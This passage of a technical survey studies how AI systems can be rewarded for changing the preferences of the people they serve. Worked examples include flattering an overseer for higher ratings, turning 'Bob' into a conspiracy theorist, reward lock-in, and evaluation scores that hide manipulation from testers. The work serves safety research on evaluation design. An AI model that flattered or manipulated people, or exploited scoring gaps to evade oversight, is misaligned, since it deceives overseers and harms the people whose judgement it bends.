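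This improves on a fixed human because the AI could manipulate the advisor, and the theorem gives a reason why it mostly wouldn't. But the reason depends on the advisor's own habits. If an overseer's standards drop after flattery, the theorem requires that she would never write a flattering summary in the assistant's place. If even one in a thousand of her summaries would be flattering, out of politeness, the assistant can conclude that flattery is safe. People often choose the newspapers, apps and friends that later distort their judgement, so this condition is likely to fail for many of the influences that matter. The advisor must also meet the conditions in every uncorrupt state that the AI can reach, including halfway through a plan that she doesn't understand. Kosoy calls the requirement unrealistic for humans in the real world.

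Two further posts relax this assumption. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* gives each action a number $L$ that measures the advisor's aversion to it. She takes the action with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably she follows her own judgement. In the simplest case, the AI can corrupt her only through an action with infinite $L$, which she would never take. The post also covers partial corruption, where her later judgements are off by a limited amount. In that case, her extra aversion to the steps that lead to the corruption must be at least as large as the discounted sum of those later errors.

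*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* allows the advisor to make mistakes, including ones that might corrupt her, at a small rate $\delta$ per step while a catastrophe is impending. Once the danger is over, she has to be sane again. In the post's example, averting the catastrophe requires a code of $n$ binary digits. The advisor searches at random and almost certainly fails when $n$ is large, while the AI almost certainly succeeds by combining its list of possible codes with her reactions. If $\bar\tau$ is the expected number of steps needed to end the danger, regret in the typical case is of order

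$$\delta\,\bar\tau^{1/4}\,(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$$

For an agent that plans a million steps ahead, the last factor is about 32,000. Ignoring constants, the guarantee is useful only if the advisor errs much less than once in 32,000 steps. A person who reads an assistant's messages all day is probably easier to influence than that.

### Preferences that change and preferences that respond

Kosoy's theorems concern the advisor's judgement, while *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* concerns a human's preferences, which can change. The assistance game repeats for $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the human has preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts first, and the assistant acts after seeing the human's action. They share a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. A human policy $\pi_H$ turns preferences into actions, and an assistant policy $\pi_A$ turns the human's actions into responses.

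The paper measures success by assistance regret. For a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, this is

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

The first sum is the reward of the best pair of policies that someone who knew all the preferences could have chosen. The second is what the human and the assistant earned while learning. The main theorems use $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. Regret then grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. The rate improves to $T^{1/2}$ if the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that lets the human tell the assistant which policy to use. Ignoring constants and logarithms, after 10,000 rounds the average reward would be at most 0.1 below 63% of the best pair's average without the code, and at most 0.01 below it with the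 code. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor above $1-1/e$ unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

These theorems hold in the paper's "oblivious" setting, where the whole sequence $\theta^{(1)}, \ldots, \theta^{(T)}$ is fixed before the first round. An overseer might care about costs until the end of the quarter and about deadlines afterwards. The assistant has to adapt to the switch but can't hasten or prevent it. This is an example of what Armstrong and colleagues (2020) call uninfluenceable reward learning, and it satisfies the premise of the earlier proof that manipulation is impossible. The assistant can't influence the human's behaviour either. In the algorithm behind the $T^{3/4}$ rate, the human computes each new policy from her own past preferences, regardless of what the assistant has done.

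In the adaptive setting, an opponent called nature chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. The paper proves that regret can then grow in proportion to $T$. The proof uses a game in which the assistant earns 1 for naming the human's preference correctly and 0 otherwise. There are $N$ possible preferences, but the human has only $N-1$ signals. With hindsight, one could choose a pair of policies that uses a separate signal for each preference except the rarest, and the assistant would be right in at least $(N-1)/N$ of the rounds.

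While they are learning, the human and the assistant choose their policies independently, given what has happened so far. For the assistant to name a preference correctly more than half the time, some signal must make it more likely than not to name that preference. No signal can do this for two preferences at once, so at least one of the $N$ preferences has no such signal. Nature picks that one, which holds the players' expected reward to at most 1/2 per round. Regret with $\alpha = 1$ is therefore at least

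$$\left(\frac{N-1}{N} - \frac{1}{2}\right)T = \frac{N-2}{2N}\,T$$

With three preferences, that is a shortfall of at least 100 over 600 rounds. The main theorems guarantee only 63% of the best reward, but with ten preferences even this weaker guarantee fails. The best pair then earns at least 0.9 per round, and 63% of that is 0.57, but Nature can still hold the players to 0.5. With three preferences, the game doesn't violate the weaker guarantee, because 63% of 2/3 is 0.42, which is less than 1/2.

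In this proof, nature is an adversary that tries to make the players fail, unlike a real person whose tastes drift towards what the assistant shows her. The result therefore doesn't rule out an assistant learning to help someone it influences, but it does show that the guarantee for changing preferences doesn't automatically extend to preferences that respond to the assistant.

Low regret would also mean something different if the assistant could influence the preferences. Suppose the best possible reward is 1 in a round when the overseer cares about costs and 0.5 when she cares about deadlines. Left alone, she alternates, and a perfect assistant earns 0.75 per round on average. A second assistant persuades her to care only about costs and earns 1 per round. Both have zero regret, because assistance regret compares each assistant with the best policies for the preferences she actually had,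 so it doesn't penalize the second assistant for increasing its reward by changing them.

### A human who is still learning

People also change because they learn what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, that give random rewards. The human suggests an arm, and the robot decides which arm to pull. The human sees the reward, but the robot sees only her suggestions.

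Each arm's average reward and the human's learning rule are fixed. But the robot determines which arms she experiences, and so it influences her beliefs about them. It can therefore influence her human state, but only by providing or withholding experience. It can't fake a reward or change how much she enjoys one.

If the human already knows the best arm and only occasionally suggests the wrong one, the robot can pull the arm she has suggested most often, and its total expected regret stays finite however long they play. Proposition 4 shows that the same strategy can fail when the human is still learning. If she always suggests the arm that has looked best so far, then in some bandit problems the average regret per round never falls to zero.

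A bandit with one familiar arm and one unfamiliar arm shows how this happens. The familiar arm always pays 0.5, and the unfamiliar one pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. The human tries the unfamiliar arm first and has a 0.2 chance of getting nothing. If that happens, she suggests the familiar arm next, and a robot that breaks ties by following her latest suggestion pulls it too. She learns nothing new about the unfamiliar arm, so she keeps suggesting the familiar one, and the robot treats each repetition as more evidence of what she wants. From then on, they earn an average of 0.3 less per round than they would from the unfamiliar arm.

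Chan and colleagues also prove that a robot can avoid this by pulling every arm at increasingly long intervals and otherwise following her most frequent suggestion. This works for any human who most often suggests the arm with the best average so far. The robot succeeds because it influences her beliefs by giving her experiences she wouldn't have sought out herself.

To measure the harm of ignoring that people learn, Chan and colleagues trained robots to help simulated people in 50-round games with four arms. Some robots trained with the same type of learner they would later help. Others trained with a simulated person who already knew the best arm but occasionally chose a different one by mistake. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help.

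| How the simulated person learns | Robot trained with this learner | Robot trained with a person who already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests the best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays with an arm after a reward, switches after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might still turn out well (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
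| Follows a near-optimal strategy (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, the robot that ignored learning left the person worse off than no robot at all. The Gittins strategy leaves little room for improvement, and the researchers attribute the small loss in the first column to their approximate training method. A robot trained with the wrong kind of learner could also do harm. The people in the first row benefited only from the robot trained with their own learning rule.

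In another version of the game, the robot moves first in each round and either pulls an arm itself or lets the human choose. Robots that trained with a learner began by pulling different arms to show her their rewards, then watched her choices, and finally pulled the arm she seemed to prefer. Robots that trained with a person who already knew the best arm never learned to show her the arms first. Doing so couldn't change what she believed, so training did not reward it.

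## Environments in which the AI can change what the person wants

The robots in the bandit experiments could change what a person believed about an arm, but not how much she enjoyed it. In Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), the person's reward function can also change, and the AI can influence how it changes. A test built on such a model can include manipulation. Its designer then has to decide whether to score the AI by the preferences the person started with, the ones the AI produced, or some others.

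### The parts of a DR-MDP

A DR-MDP is a tuple $M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$. As in an ordinary MDP, $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything inside the person that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, so it is a human state as defined earlier. The transition function gives the joint probability of the next state and the next human state:

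$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The proof that nobody can manipulate a fixed human uses a table $K(\theta_{t+1} \mid \theta_t)$, in which $\theta_{t+1}$ depends only on $\theta_t$. In a DR-MDP, $\theta_{t+1}$ also depends on the AI's action $a_t$, so the proof no longer applies.

The last part is a family of reward functions, $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, one for each $\theta$ in $\Theta$. Each function rates every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a state other than $\theta$. For example, a sober man can have a view about whether a friend should give him his car keys when he is drunk, and he may judge the same event differently once he is drunk.

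Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward function in a given state as whatever the best available reward-learning method would infer from the person in that state. Such a method makes mistakes. For example, it may conclude that people value clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Recovering a "true" reward function instead would require either a complete model of human error or a person who makes no errors.

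The designer also has to decide what belongs in $\theta$ and what in $s$. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants an AI to serve it. If hunger is part of $\theta$, serving breakfast changes the human state and a test would record it as influence, but if hunger is part of $s$, the test would record no influence. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count hunger or a mere change of belief as a change in the reward function, but they doubt that reward learning can fully separate such factors from preferences.

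To define influence formally, they compare each policy with the inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. If $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1})$ is the course of the human state, then its distribution under inaction, $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$, is the natural reward evolution. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

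As before, an influence incentive means that this inequality holds for every optimal policy. If it holds for no policy at all, Carroll and colleagues call the DR-MDP uninfluenceable. Every test with a fixed human model is in this class.

This definition of an incentive is broader than the everyday one because it includes side effects. For example, an objective might reward the AI only for acting as randomly as possible. The objective does not refer to the person, but it still creates an influence incentive if random behaviour happens to change them. A tester who finds such an incentive knows what a successful optimiser would do to the person, but not whether the system would plan that effect.

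### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts Bob in the influenced state, in which he is a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state, or leaves him there. Each version of Bob rates both actions:

| Whose rating | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
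| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

The ratings for showing the theories come from Carroll and colleagues' discussion of Bob, and the ratings for doing nothing come from another of their examples, which they describe as mathematically identical.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and each step counts as he rates it at the time. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories at every step, he rates the first step at −100 and each later step at 100. Over $H$ steps the AI earns $100(H-1) - 100$, compared with $10H$ for inaction. Influence is therefore better when

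$$100(H-1) - 100 > 10H, \quad\text{or}\quad H > \tfrac{20}{9} \approx 2.2$$

The table compares this Bob with a frozen Bob, who keeps his natural preferences whatever the AI shows him. If the AI does nothing, it earns the same with either Bob.

| Steps | Inaction, either Bob | Influence at every step, Bob can change | Influence at every step, frozen Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
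| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

With three steps, the AI can't do better by delaying or by stopping early. If it waits one step before showing Bob the theories, it earns 10, and if it stops after two steps, it earns −100. The only optimal plan is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist at once and keep him that way.

When Bob's dislike of conspiracy theories is frozen, inaction is best at every horizon. A tester would see that the AI never shows him conspiracy theories and might conclude that it respects his wishes. This apparent respect would end as soon as his wishes could change. If the tester instead froze Bob in his influenced state, the AI would show him conspiracy theories at every step, and the test would record him as satisfied.

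Bob's two reward functions disagree about the best policy. By natural Bob's ratings, the AI should never show him the theories, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. By influenced Bob's ratings, it should always show them, even if he later stops being one. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ when $R_\theta$ rates every step. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal for every reachable reward function, so that the sets of optimal policies have no member in common:

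$$\bigcap_{\theta \in \Theta} \arg\max_{\pi} EU_\theta(\pi) = \varnothing$$

An ordinary MDP has only one reward function, so there is no ambiguity about whether the AI should serve what a person wants before or after it influences them. A designer who models the person's preferences as fixed removes the disagreement between those preferences, along with the possibility of manipulation.

### Adding preferences to the state

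A programmer who makes $\theta$ part of the state must still choose the reward values. The problem would then be an ordinary MDP with a single reward function, $R(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$, which a standard algorithm could solve once those values were set. In the step in which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, $\theta_t$ is natural and $\theta_{t+1}$ is influenced. The reward for that step could be −100, because Bob objects beforehand, or 100, because he approves afterwards.

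Most programmers would probably use $\theta_t$, the human state at the start of the step. That amounts to choosing real-time scoring, which rewards the AI for influencing Bob. Without that default, the larger state leaves open which human state to use for scoring. The notation also makes it harder to express that a person can object now to a future in which someone has manipulated them and they are happy about it. In a DR-MDP, $R_{\text{natural}}$ rates that future.

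A theorem in the paper's appendix supports the same point. Let $\xi$ be the complete record of a run, including every state, human state and action, and let $U(\xi)$ be any rule that scores the record. Carroll and colleagues prove that some ordinary MDP has the same optimal policies as $U$. Its state stores the full history, and its only reward is $U(\xi)$, given at the end. The construction works equally well for a rule that favours natural Bob and a rule that favours influenced Bob, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

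The mathematics alone can't settle the choice. In an example with the same numbers as Bob's, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, while energised Diana rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would say that the AI should leave Bob alone but may nudge Diana. A rule that considers only the states, actions, transitions and rewards can't make this distinction, because they are the same in both cases.

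Carroll and colleagues accept that the two cases look identical only because the model leaves something out, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. But they doubt that designers could write down everything morally relevant for a system that works in open-ended settings. The problem is easier in a safety test, because the tester invented Bob and Diana and can decide in advance which changes count as failures, even if she has no general rule that a deployed AI could use to make the same judgment.

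### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a DR-MDP by applying them to Bob, Diana and several others. One of these is Derek, whom they adapt from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. If left alone, he never pursues this ambition. An AI can encourage him to write, but once he lives as a poet he dislikes it and rates every step at −10.

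In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is short for $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, sums run over all steps, and the AI maximises the expected value. Bob starts in his natural state.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Best policy with Bob | Best policy with Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Influence him, from three steps on | Leave him alone |
| Final | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | Influence him | Encourage him until the last step, then stop |
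| Initial | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural-shift | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(t)$ | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies without influence | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$ for the current step only | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
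| Privileged | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for one chosen $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ |
| ParetoUD | No sum; a policy that every $\theta$ rates at least as high as inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Real-time scoring lets the AI gain by turning the person into someone who gives higher ratings, even though the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning are scored in a similar way when they count each click as it happens. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of DR-MDPs, real-time scoring always creates an influence incentive if the horizon is long enough and the changed person's average rating can exceed the best average available without the change.

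An AI can also influence what a person wants without using words. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a player and a robot make soup together. Each soup requires three onion deliveries and one plate delivery, and earns 25 points. The player also earns $\theta$ points for each onion delivery and $1-\theta$ for each plate delivery, and comes to like whatever they do. Delivering an onion changes $\theta$ to $(1+\theta)/2$, and delivering a plate changes it to $\theta/2$. Each soup can give one extra point to a player who cares only about plates ($\theta = 0$) and three to a player who cares only about onions. Under real-time scoring, the robot therefore has a reason to stand in front of the plates until the player gives up and carries onions. Three onion deliveries raise $\theta$ from 0 to 0.875.

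Final scoring has the person judge everything in hindsight, because people often understand their interests better after the event. Carroll and colleagues liken this to standard RLHF training of language models, where people compare finished answers. An answer can win approval because it flatters the reader, sounds authoritative or leaves out bad news. The AI has even more freedom to influence the person here than under real-time scoring, because the person's earlier objections don't affect the score. In Bob's case, influencing him scores higher after a single step, since influenced Bob rates that step at 100, whereas natural Bob would have rated inaction at 10.

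The best policy with Derek is to encourage him to write at every step except the last. This works if his ambition returns when he gives up poetry, because the ambitious Derek then judges the record and approves of all the writing that made him unhappy as a poet.

Initial scoring ignores any change in the person, so it might seem to give the AI no reason to cause one. It corresponds to a common two-stage procedure in which developers first train a reward model on people's feedback and then train an AI to score well on that model. Carroll and colleagues point out two problems.

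The AI may keep people's preferences as they were when the developers learned them, which is called reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the AI shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he returns to his natural state by chance, the AI influences him again, against his current wishes. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because if the AI has kept him in the influenced state, he will ask to stay there. In the kitchen, a robot that serves a player's initial love of plates has a reason to stop the player from picking up even one onion, since picking one up would raise $\theta$ to 0.5 and the player might come to prefer onions. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial judgements might likewise encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that the patient would otherwise have questioned.

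The other problem is that the AI may change people to satisfy their initial preferences. Suppose ambitious Derek rates each step as a poet at 5 and each step without poetry at 0. Over ten steps, encouraging him earns the AI 50 by his initial preferences, and doing nothing earns 0. But after the first step Derek dislikes his life and rates each step at −10, so his own ratings total $5 - 9 \times 10 = -85$. Even if he rated each of these later steps at −1,000, the AI would still encourage him, because its objective doesn't include his new ratings. The AI is rewarded for Derek's writing, not for the change in preferences that comes with it.

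In another example, the AI can achieve a person's original goal only by changing his preferences. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. He therefore drinks one, and rates his situation at −1. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units or four. The best policy under his initial preferences is to make him aim for three, because he then drinks the two units he originally wanted, which scores 0 under those preferences. With his new preferences, Charlie rates the same situation at −5, because he misses his new target and worries about it.

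Natural-shift scoring uses the preferences the person would have had at each step without the AI. It avoids lock-in when the person would have changed anyway. If a teenager would have outgrown a taste for pranks by the age of 25, it uses the adult's preferences to score the AI's help at 25. Path-specific objectives, which block rewards that reach the AI through changes in a person, have a related aim. Natural-shift scoring still recommends the same encouragement as initial scoring for Derek, because he would have stayed ambitious without the AI. It also gives the AI no credit for helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached on their own.

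Privileged scoring uses a single reward function, $\theta^*$, that someone has judged to be the right one. One version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should serve the preferences people would have if they "knew more, thought faster". The objective works well if the chosen function leads to good behaviour, but choosing one is difficult. A designer who picks influenced Bob's reward function gets an AI that spreads conspiracy theories. Serving a preference that seems worth serving can also harm the person who holds it. An AI that serves ambitious Derek still turns him into an unhappy poet.

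Designers can also forbid influence outright. Constrained real-time scoring allows only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged, and then maximises the person's ratings as they occur. By definition this prevents influence, but it also rules out teaching. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy left is to do nothing.

A myopic objective counts only the current step, so the AI gets no reward from the person's later ratings. Under this objective, the AI leaves natural Bob alone but keeps showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them. The objective also fails to prevent influence that earns reward immediately, such as clickbait. An AI that ignores the future is also less useful for any task that requires planning.

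ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and it uses all the reachable reward functions. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if its expected total rewards satisfy

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

ParetoUD considers only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. From these it selects one that is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other qualifying policy is better for some version of the person and at least as good for all the others. This allows influence that all the versions agree on. Each of the other seven objectives can, in some setting, select a policy that leaves at least one version worse off than if the AI had done nothing.

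The drawback is that any version of the person can veto a policy. Tired Diana rates peace at 10, so an AI that nudges her at every step qualifies only if she rates nudges at 10 or more. A rating of 9 would disqualify the policy, even if energised Diana rated every nudge at a million.

The criterion may also be too permissive. Carroll and colleagues list a policy of making Charlie anxious enough to aim for three units as optimal under ParetoUD, and mark it as hard to assess. Every version of Charlie would rather drink two units than one. Each version's anxiety is built into his own reward function, so it affects his rating of every policy equally, and the AI is not penalized for causing it.

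### Scores that hide the manipulation

If the human model in a test can be influenced, the AI can manipulate it, but the tester may still miss the manipulation. The table shows scores for two AIs, each interacting for ten steps with the Bob whose preferences can change. One AI does nothing, and the other shows him conspiracy theories at every step.

| Whose preferences score the run | Inaction | Influence at every step |
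|---|---|---|
| Bob at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bob at the start | 100 | −1,000 |

If a tester asks Bob at the end how satisfied he is, the manipulator will get ten times the score of the AI that left him alone, and a developer who used that score to choose between models would pick the wrong one. In this respect the test is worse than one with a fixed human, where a measure of changes in the human gives every system the same result and so can't favour a manipulator.

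Scoring by the initial preferences catches the manipulation of Bob, but it doesn't work in every case. It gives 50 points to an AI that makes Derek miserable and 0 to one that leaves him alone. It also gives −1,000 to Diana's trainer, even if the tester thinks the exercise is good for her.

A simulator gives the tester a better option because it stores the human state. She can run the simulated person once with the AI and once with the inaction policy, repeat this with different random numbers, and compare the two distributions of $\theta$. This measures influence separately from satisfaction. She can also score each run with every reachable reward function. If the AI's behaviour scores higher than inaction under all of them, the influence may be acceptable, though Charlie's anxiety shows that this agreement isn't always enough. If the ranking depends on the reward function, as it does for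 Bob, she still has to judge which change is acceptable, because averaging the scores can't settle that.

The definition of influence registers any difference between the distributions, however small, so a tester also needs a measure of size. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, compare the average human state under the AI's policy $\pi$ with the average under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

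$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The function $d$ measures distance. The limits would apply to both the change at any one step and the total change over the whole run. But an average can hide large effects. If a news recommender pushes a moderate reader far to the left in half of the runs and equally far to the right in the other half, the reader's average position is still moderate and $\Delta_\theta$ is zero. To detect this, a tester would have to compare the full distributions, or repeat the runs with the same random numbers, with and without the AI.

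### Where inaction is the wrong comparison

All of these measures depend on the baseline, and for some systems it is unclear what inaction would mean. A recommender that does nothing might show an empty page, posts in date order or the posts with the most votes, and each would affect users differently. Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the baseline in one of their examples because they expect a site that ranks posts by votes to show it, but they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. They argue that the baseline is still useful for theoretical analysis and that designers should be especially cautious in domains where they can't define one.

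Researchers can sometimes approximate inaction with real people. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised study before the 2018 US election in which deactivating Facebook led participants to consume less news, become less politically polarised and report higher well-being. The study measured the effect of removing the whole platform, including friends' messages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm. A measured difference also doesn't settle whether the influence was bad, since people may welcome lower polarisation and regret the loss of news.

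Kanwal and Tran say that a no-intervention baseline helps limit manipulation but is not enough when people's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, as in discrimination, addiction and violence. In such cases, they argue, intervention may be needed to preserve a person's agency.

Suppose a man would become addicted to gambling if an AI did nothing. An AI that helps him avoid this has influenced him, because his preferences develop differently than if it had done nothing. Constrained real-time scoring rules out the help. Natural-shift scoring evaluates it partly by the preferences of the addict he would have become, who may prefer an evening at the casino to anything the AI offers. Under ParetoUD, the addict can veto the help as long as the addicted state is reachable. A test that treats every departure from inaction as a failure would reject this AI and accept one that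 did nothing while he lost his savings.

The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an educational assistant, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor. A test would then register influence only where the assistant changed the pupil differently than a tutor would have. This seems a fairer standard for teaching, but it makes the choice of baseline a moral judgement. If a tester compared a sales assistant with a pushy salesperson, ordinary high-pressure selling would count as no influence.

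### Beneficial influence

The case for allowing some influence is strong. People use educational assistants and therapy chatbots because they want to change, so an AI that had no influence on them would be useless for these purposes. Kanwal and Tran go further, arguing that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable. They treat alignment as the problem of controlling how a person's preferences develop.

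Their model separates parts that a DR-MDP puts together. It has a human state $\theta_t$ for preferences, which range from momentary wants to lasting values, and another state, $b_t$, for beliefs about the world. It also distinguishes the AI's action from the way the designers present it, for example in an interface. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

- It must not create too much conflict between the person's wants, goals, commitments and values.
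- The person must not regret the outcome too much at the end.
- The total amount and the speed of preference change must stay within limits.
- Factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
- When the AI is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their future options open.

Bob and Derek show why more than one constraint is necessary. Influenced Bob has no regrets at the end, so a rule against regret, like final scoring, would allow the AI to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The rule about factual errors prevents this if the theories are false. That rule wouldn't protect Derek, because he needs no false beliefs to become a poet, but the rule against regret would, because he dislikes the life he ends up with.

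Kanwal and Tran give a harder case, in which a recommender gradually shifts a viewer towards short, highly stimulating videos and shortens her attention span. She may hold no false beliefs about the videos and may have no regrets afterwards. The framework would then have to rely mainly on its limits on preference change, whose effect depends on a baseline, a measure of distance and numerical limits that Kanwal and Tran do not specify. They describe the framework as a sketch and report no experiments with it, so it identifies the quantities to measure but not yet what result would be a pass.

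They also criticise ParetoUD as too conservative, saying that inaction always satisfies the criterion because it leaves the person's reward function unchanged. That reason doesn't fit the criterion's definition. In a DR-MDP, people can change under inaction, and a Bob who starts out influenced returns to his natural state when the AI does nothing. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable because the criterion compares policies with inaction. But ParetoUD doesn't always select inaction. If another policy is better for one version of the person and no worse for the rest, inaction isn't Pareto-efficient. The complaint about conservatism still has merit, because such a policy often won't exist when the versions disagree as sharply as Bob's or Diana's.

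### Whether the examples are fair

Bob is a poor model of a real person because he has only two mental states and the AI has only two actions. Carroll and colleagues reply that they need the examples only to prove that each objective can fail. A single counterexample, even in a very simple environment, refutes the claim that an objective never rewards unwanted influence. It doesn't show how often the failure would happen with real people, and they name realistic settings with human data as the next step.

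They also assume that the AI knows every reward function and exactly how its actions change the person. A real system would have to learn both. This assumption strengthens their main conclusion, because Bob's two reward functions still conflict even when nothing about him is uncertain.

A reward function in a DR-MDP assigns reward to states and actions, but it can't directly assign reward to the change from one human state to another. Someone might accept whatever political opinions she comes to hold and still object to an AI choosing them for her. A DR-MDP can represent this objection only indirectly, by assigning low reward to actions that would change her opinions.

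A defender of real-time scoring could accept the numbers and argue that Bob may be better off as a conspiracy theorist, because he loses 110 points in the first step, compared with inaction, and gains 90 in every later one. This argument assumes that one can add up a person's well-being over time, and that 100 points from influenced Bob are worth as much as 100 points from natural Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The argument also requires a method of rating both versions of Bob on the same scale.

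Another defence is that natural Bob has understated his objection. If becoming a conspiracy theorist would ruin the rest of his life, he should rate the first step much lower than −100. Over 10 steps he would need to rate it at −800 to make inaction as good as influence, and over 100 steps at −8,900. But a Bob who chooses his ratings to get a particular result is voting strategically, and influenced Bob can do the same. In the 10-step case, he only needs to raise his own rating from 100 to 101 to make influence optimal again. Natural Bob could then lower his rating further, and the two could continue this indefinitely.

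## How the planning horizon and the learning algorithm hide an incentive

Bob can change, but an AI that maximises his real-time ratings over two steps does not influence him, because doing so yields a net gain only from the third step on. A test can therefore include a human who can be influenced and still show no influence. The system may not plan far enough ahead, or its training may never connect a later reward with the earlier action that produced it.

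### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes whether an incentive is present, whether it is revealed to the learner, and whether the learner pursues it. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's performance, such as its reward or accuracy. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it does behave that way. A hidden incentive is present but not revealed.

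Over ten steps, the assistant has an incentive to flatter, because spending one step on flattery raises its rating for each later step of honest work from 0.6 to 0.9. An algorithm that learns only from each step's own rating won't detect this incentive, because the step spent on flattery earns 0. An algorithm that learns from the ten-step total could detect it, but won't learn to flatter if training ends before it has tried flattery. With a fixed overseer, the incentive doesn't exist. In all three cases, the tester sees an assistant that works honestly.

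Developers often hide incentives on purpose. A system would score better on its final test if it could fit its predictions to the test answers, so developers keep those answers out of training. Hiding an incentive to influence people could be useful in the same way. But the protection would then depend on the training procedure, so developers could remove it by changing that procedure, even if they left the environment and the reward unchanged.

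In a complicated environment, it is hard to tell whether an incentive is hidden from the learner or the learner was too weak, too briefly trained or too unlucky to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments, which they call unit tests, simple enough that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it. Neither contains a person, but each has a state that is like a person's in that the learner's action changes it and it affects how well the learner does next.

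### A bad prediction that makes the next one easier

In the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, at every step. Both have a mean of zero. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1, and the variance of $y_1$ is $s\sigma^2$, where the state $s$ is either 0 or 1. The learner's loss is its squared error, so the intended solution is to predict 0 for both. But the prediction $\hat y_2$ also sets the next state:

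$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat y_2 > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for $y_2$, then $y_1$ will be exactly 0 at the next step. Suppose $\sigma^2 = 1$. A learner that always predicts 0 for both has an expected loss of 2 per step. One that keeps $\hat y_2$ just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to its loss on $y_2$, but it makes $y_1$ predictable and so reduces its loss on $y_1$ from 1 to 0, for a total of about 1.25.

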